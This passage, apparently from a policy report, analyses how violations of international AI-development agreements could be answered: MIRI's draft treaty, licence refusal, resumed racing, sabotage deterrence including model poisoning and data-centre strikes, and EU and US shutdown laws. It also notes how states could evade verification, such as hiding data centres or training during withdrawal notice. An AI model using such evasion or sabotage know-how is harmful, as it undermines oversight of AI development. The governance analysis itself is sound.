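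Russia showed with New START that a state can also stop cooperating without leaving a treaty. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but said nothing about suspension. President Putin nevertheless suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

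An AI developer's government could likewise refuse inspections while insisting that every run stayed below the threshold. The American response to Russia was proportionate, but it left both sides knowing less. A scheme could instead specify in advance that suspending inspections counts as withdrawal, so the other states would not have to argue about what the suspension meant.

### What MIRI's draft agreement provides

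Research on AI agreements has paid more attention to detecting violations than to responding to them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves enforcement out of its scope. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes a shortage of concrete enforcement proposals likely to influence major states, and suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline.

Under Scher and colleagues' Article XI, a member that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can find a violation and require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

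The Council makes such decisions by consensus, and the draft has no exception for a member accused of a violation. The United States and China could therefore each block any finding or penalty against itself. Article XI might work against a third country that both wanted to restrain, but it would be of little use in a dispute between the two.

Article XII of the draft agreement lets any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The member may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy them by military force. Unless time is short, it should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset and visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate.

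The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but it would again need consensus to find that a member had gone too far. The consensus rule, which protects an accused member from the Council, would therefore also protect that member's attacker. For example, if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on weak evidence, the United States could veto the finding against it.

Scher and colleagues spell out these powers because they think clear consequences strengthen deterrence. They also stress that force is a last resort and must stop once the threat has gone. Their argument depends on governments believing that superintelligence could kill everyone, since a state that believed this would probably act whether or not a treaty allowed it. The promise not to retaliate is much less convincing, because no government can credibly commit in advance to accept an airstrike on its territory.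 The draft cites the bombing of Iran as a precedent, but that bombing ended the inspections there.

Article XV requires 12 months' notice for withdrawal. During that time, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. This requirement goes well beyond the withdrawal terms of existing arms treaties, but a state could also use the notice period to train AI models.

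Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make the withdrawal terms harder to ignore. The United States and China could install off-switches in each other's chip clusters, several states could license all new chips, or members could put important data centres in third countries, where the others could confiscate them. They prefer minimal measures and leave these out of the draft. That choice makes the agreement easier to sign, but a state leaving in bad faith would keep its chips until somebody took them by force.

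### Refusing licences and resuming the race

Refusing licences is the most direct response for an approval scheme. One approver can do this alone if approval must be unanimous, and nobody has to enter the violator's territory. Refusal also limits the use of an illegally trained model. Inspectors cannot reliably make a state delete every copy, but serving millions of users takes many chips, and those chips would stop running without licences.

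A few uncontrolled chips could still run the model on a small scale. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at one byte each, take up 405 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Refusing licences could therefore limit the violator's economic gains much more than its ability to plan one cyberattack or study the model.

The approvers might also hesitate to order a complete shutdown because it is so severe. If a state missed one reporting deadline, few governments would want to shut down its hospitals' AI systems. The approvers could instead stop licensing training while letting finished models run, or license only 90% of the state's chips until it readmitted inspectors.

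The verification-only agreements that Aarne and Petrie describe rely on reciprocity instead. The injured state can stop complying without anyone's permission, which makes its threat to do so credible.

The history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows the weakness of reciprocity. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014, tried for years to bring it back into compliance, and withdrew in 2019. Withdrawal freed the United States to build the same class of missile but did not remove any Russian ones. States that answer a forbidden training run with more training runs likewise recover some of their position but lose the safety the agreement was meant to provide.

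### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of deterrence by sabotage "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks escalating from cyberattacks and the secret poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

The threat has one advantage over a treaty, because no state needs to consent to it and none can veto it. An approval scheme could also use it as a backstop against a state that goes ahead with training after a signature is refused.

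The analogy between sabotage and nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage has to succeed before the model is finished and copied. The attacker must therefore know where the training run is taking place and roughly how far it has got. A state that kept its data centre secret would face no threat of sabotage, so deterrence needs much the same detection as a treaty but gives inspectors no right of entry.

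Light sabotage may barely delay a training run. A developer that saves 10,000 checkpoints during a 116-day run saves one about every 17 minutes, so if a cyberattack crashed the cluster, the developer would lose only those few minutes of work and the time needed to restart. To cause a long delay, the attacker would have to corrupt the checkpoints unnoticed or destroy the hardware. Destroying hardware in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and the country might have trouble telling a limited strike on a data centre from the start of a larger attack.

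The trigger for unilateral action is also unclear. A treaty can set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a government acting alone has to decide when a rival's progress has become intolerable. It may bomb an ordinary commercial project if it acts too early, or find the model already built if it waits too long. *Against racing to AGI* says that deterrence may be only temporary and unstable, though it might buy time to find better social safeguards.

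### A state that makes its own chips

All these responses are weaker against a state that can replace the chips it loses.

| Response | Who has to act | Effect on a state that buys its chips | Effect on a state that makes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing licences | One approver, under unanimity | Most of its large clusters stop | Only its licensed chips stop |
| Denying supply | Exporters of chips, memory and machinery | It gets no new chips, but unlicensed ones keep working | Production slows |
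| Economic sanctions | Its main trading partners | Costs build up over months or years | Similar costs, with more scope for retaliation if its economy is large |
| Resuming training | Any rival with a frontier developer | Its lead shrinks after a delay | The same |
| Sabotage | A state willing to risk escalation | Lost chips are hard to replace | Lost chips are easier to replace |

If the violator were China, for example, refusing licences would not affect Huawei chips that lack the check, and Huawei could probably replace the computing power of a lost cluster of 25,000 H100s within weeks. Denying Huawei foreign memory and machinery would slow production, but these controls take years to have their full effect, so they must begin long before anyone finds a violation. If they are already in force when the violation occurs, other states have little more to threaten China with.

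Broad economic sanctions would be costly for both sides. China could again restrict rare earth exports, and countries that control other essential materials could restrict those too. The United States would be at least as hard to punish, because many other countries depend on its cloud companies.

Resuming training is the response that rivals are most likely to carry out against such a state, because it requires no coalition and attacks nobody. However, it deters only a government that fears a race, and only if the rivals have kept enough chips and skilled staff to catch up. A government confident of winning would accept the race. Without a stronger peaceful response, the other states could tell this government that its run violated the agreement but could not make it stop.

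### Firms under one government's law

A government has far more options against a company in its own territory. It can fine the company, get a court order to stop a run, prosecute the managers or send police into the data centre. It can also order a cloud provider to cut off a customer, which is powerful because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. However, some of those companies are also frontier developers and do not depend on anyone else's cloud.

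The EU's AI Act includes some of these powers. A developer whose general-purpose model passes, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Developers do not need permission to train. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover some of the training runs that other states would most want to stop.

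American lawmakers put forward stronger measures in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main power | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A licence before an advanced model's release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
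| SAFE AI Act | Government testing before internal or external use, and limits on the pace of development | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal by Lori Trahan |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to an approval scheme, but the approval comes after training. By then the developer has the finished model and could use it internally or have it stolen. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier, during development. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or the "inputs" to their development, which could presumably include compute. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

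The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under this power, a developer could start a training run without approval, and the government could stop it only after identifying an emergency.

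A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the maximum rate, fines over 116 days would total $2.3 billion, almost three times the launch price of 25,000 H100s. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach that prompted the bill involved a model OpenAI had not released.

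California may act sooner than Congress. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. They would also require independent safety testing at every stage, including training, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals for future legislation and are not yet binding.

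The federal bills have better prospects in the new Congress, but they will have to be reintroduced if the current one does not pass them by early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has resisted measures that could hold the industry back, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026). Overriding his veto would take two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so the bills would need many Republican votes.

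Neither the EU's act nor any of these American proposals requires several independent parties to consent before training begins. According to Senator Schiff's office (2026), a bill he and others proposed in July would cover agreements among companies to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, provided the companies give written notice first. Such agreements would be voluntary, and a company that stayed out could still release its model.

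A national law could give foreign governments a veto over large training runs by making it a crime to start one without their signatures. Courts could then enforce the veto against companies, but the legislature could repeal the law whenever the veto became inconvenient. MIRI's draft treaty, which no government has adopted, would apply the same idea internationally. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve in writing before training started.
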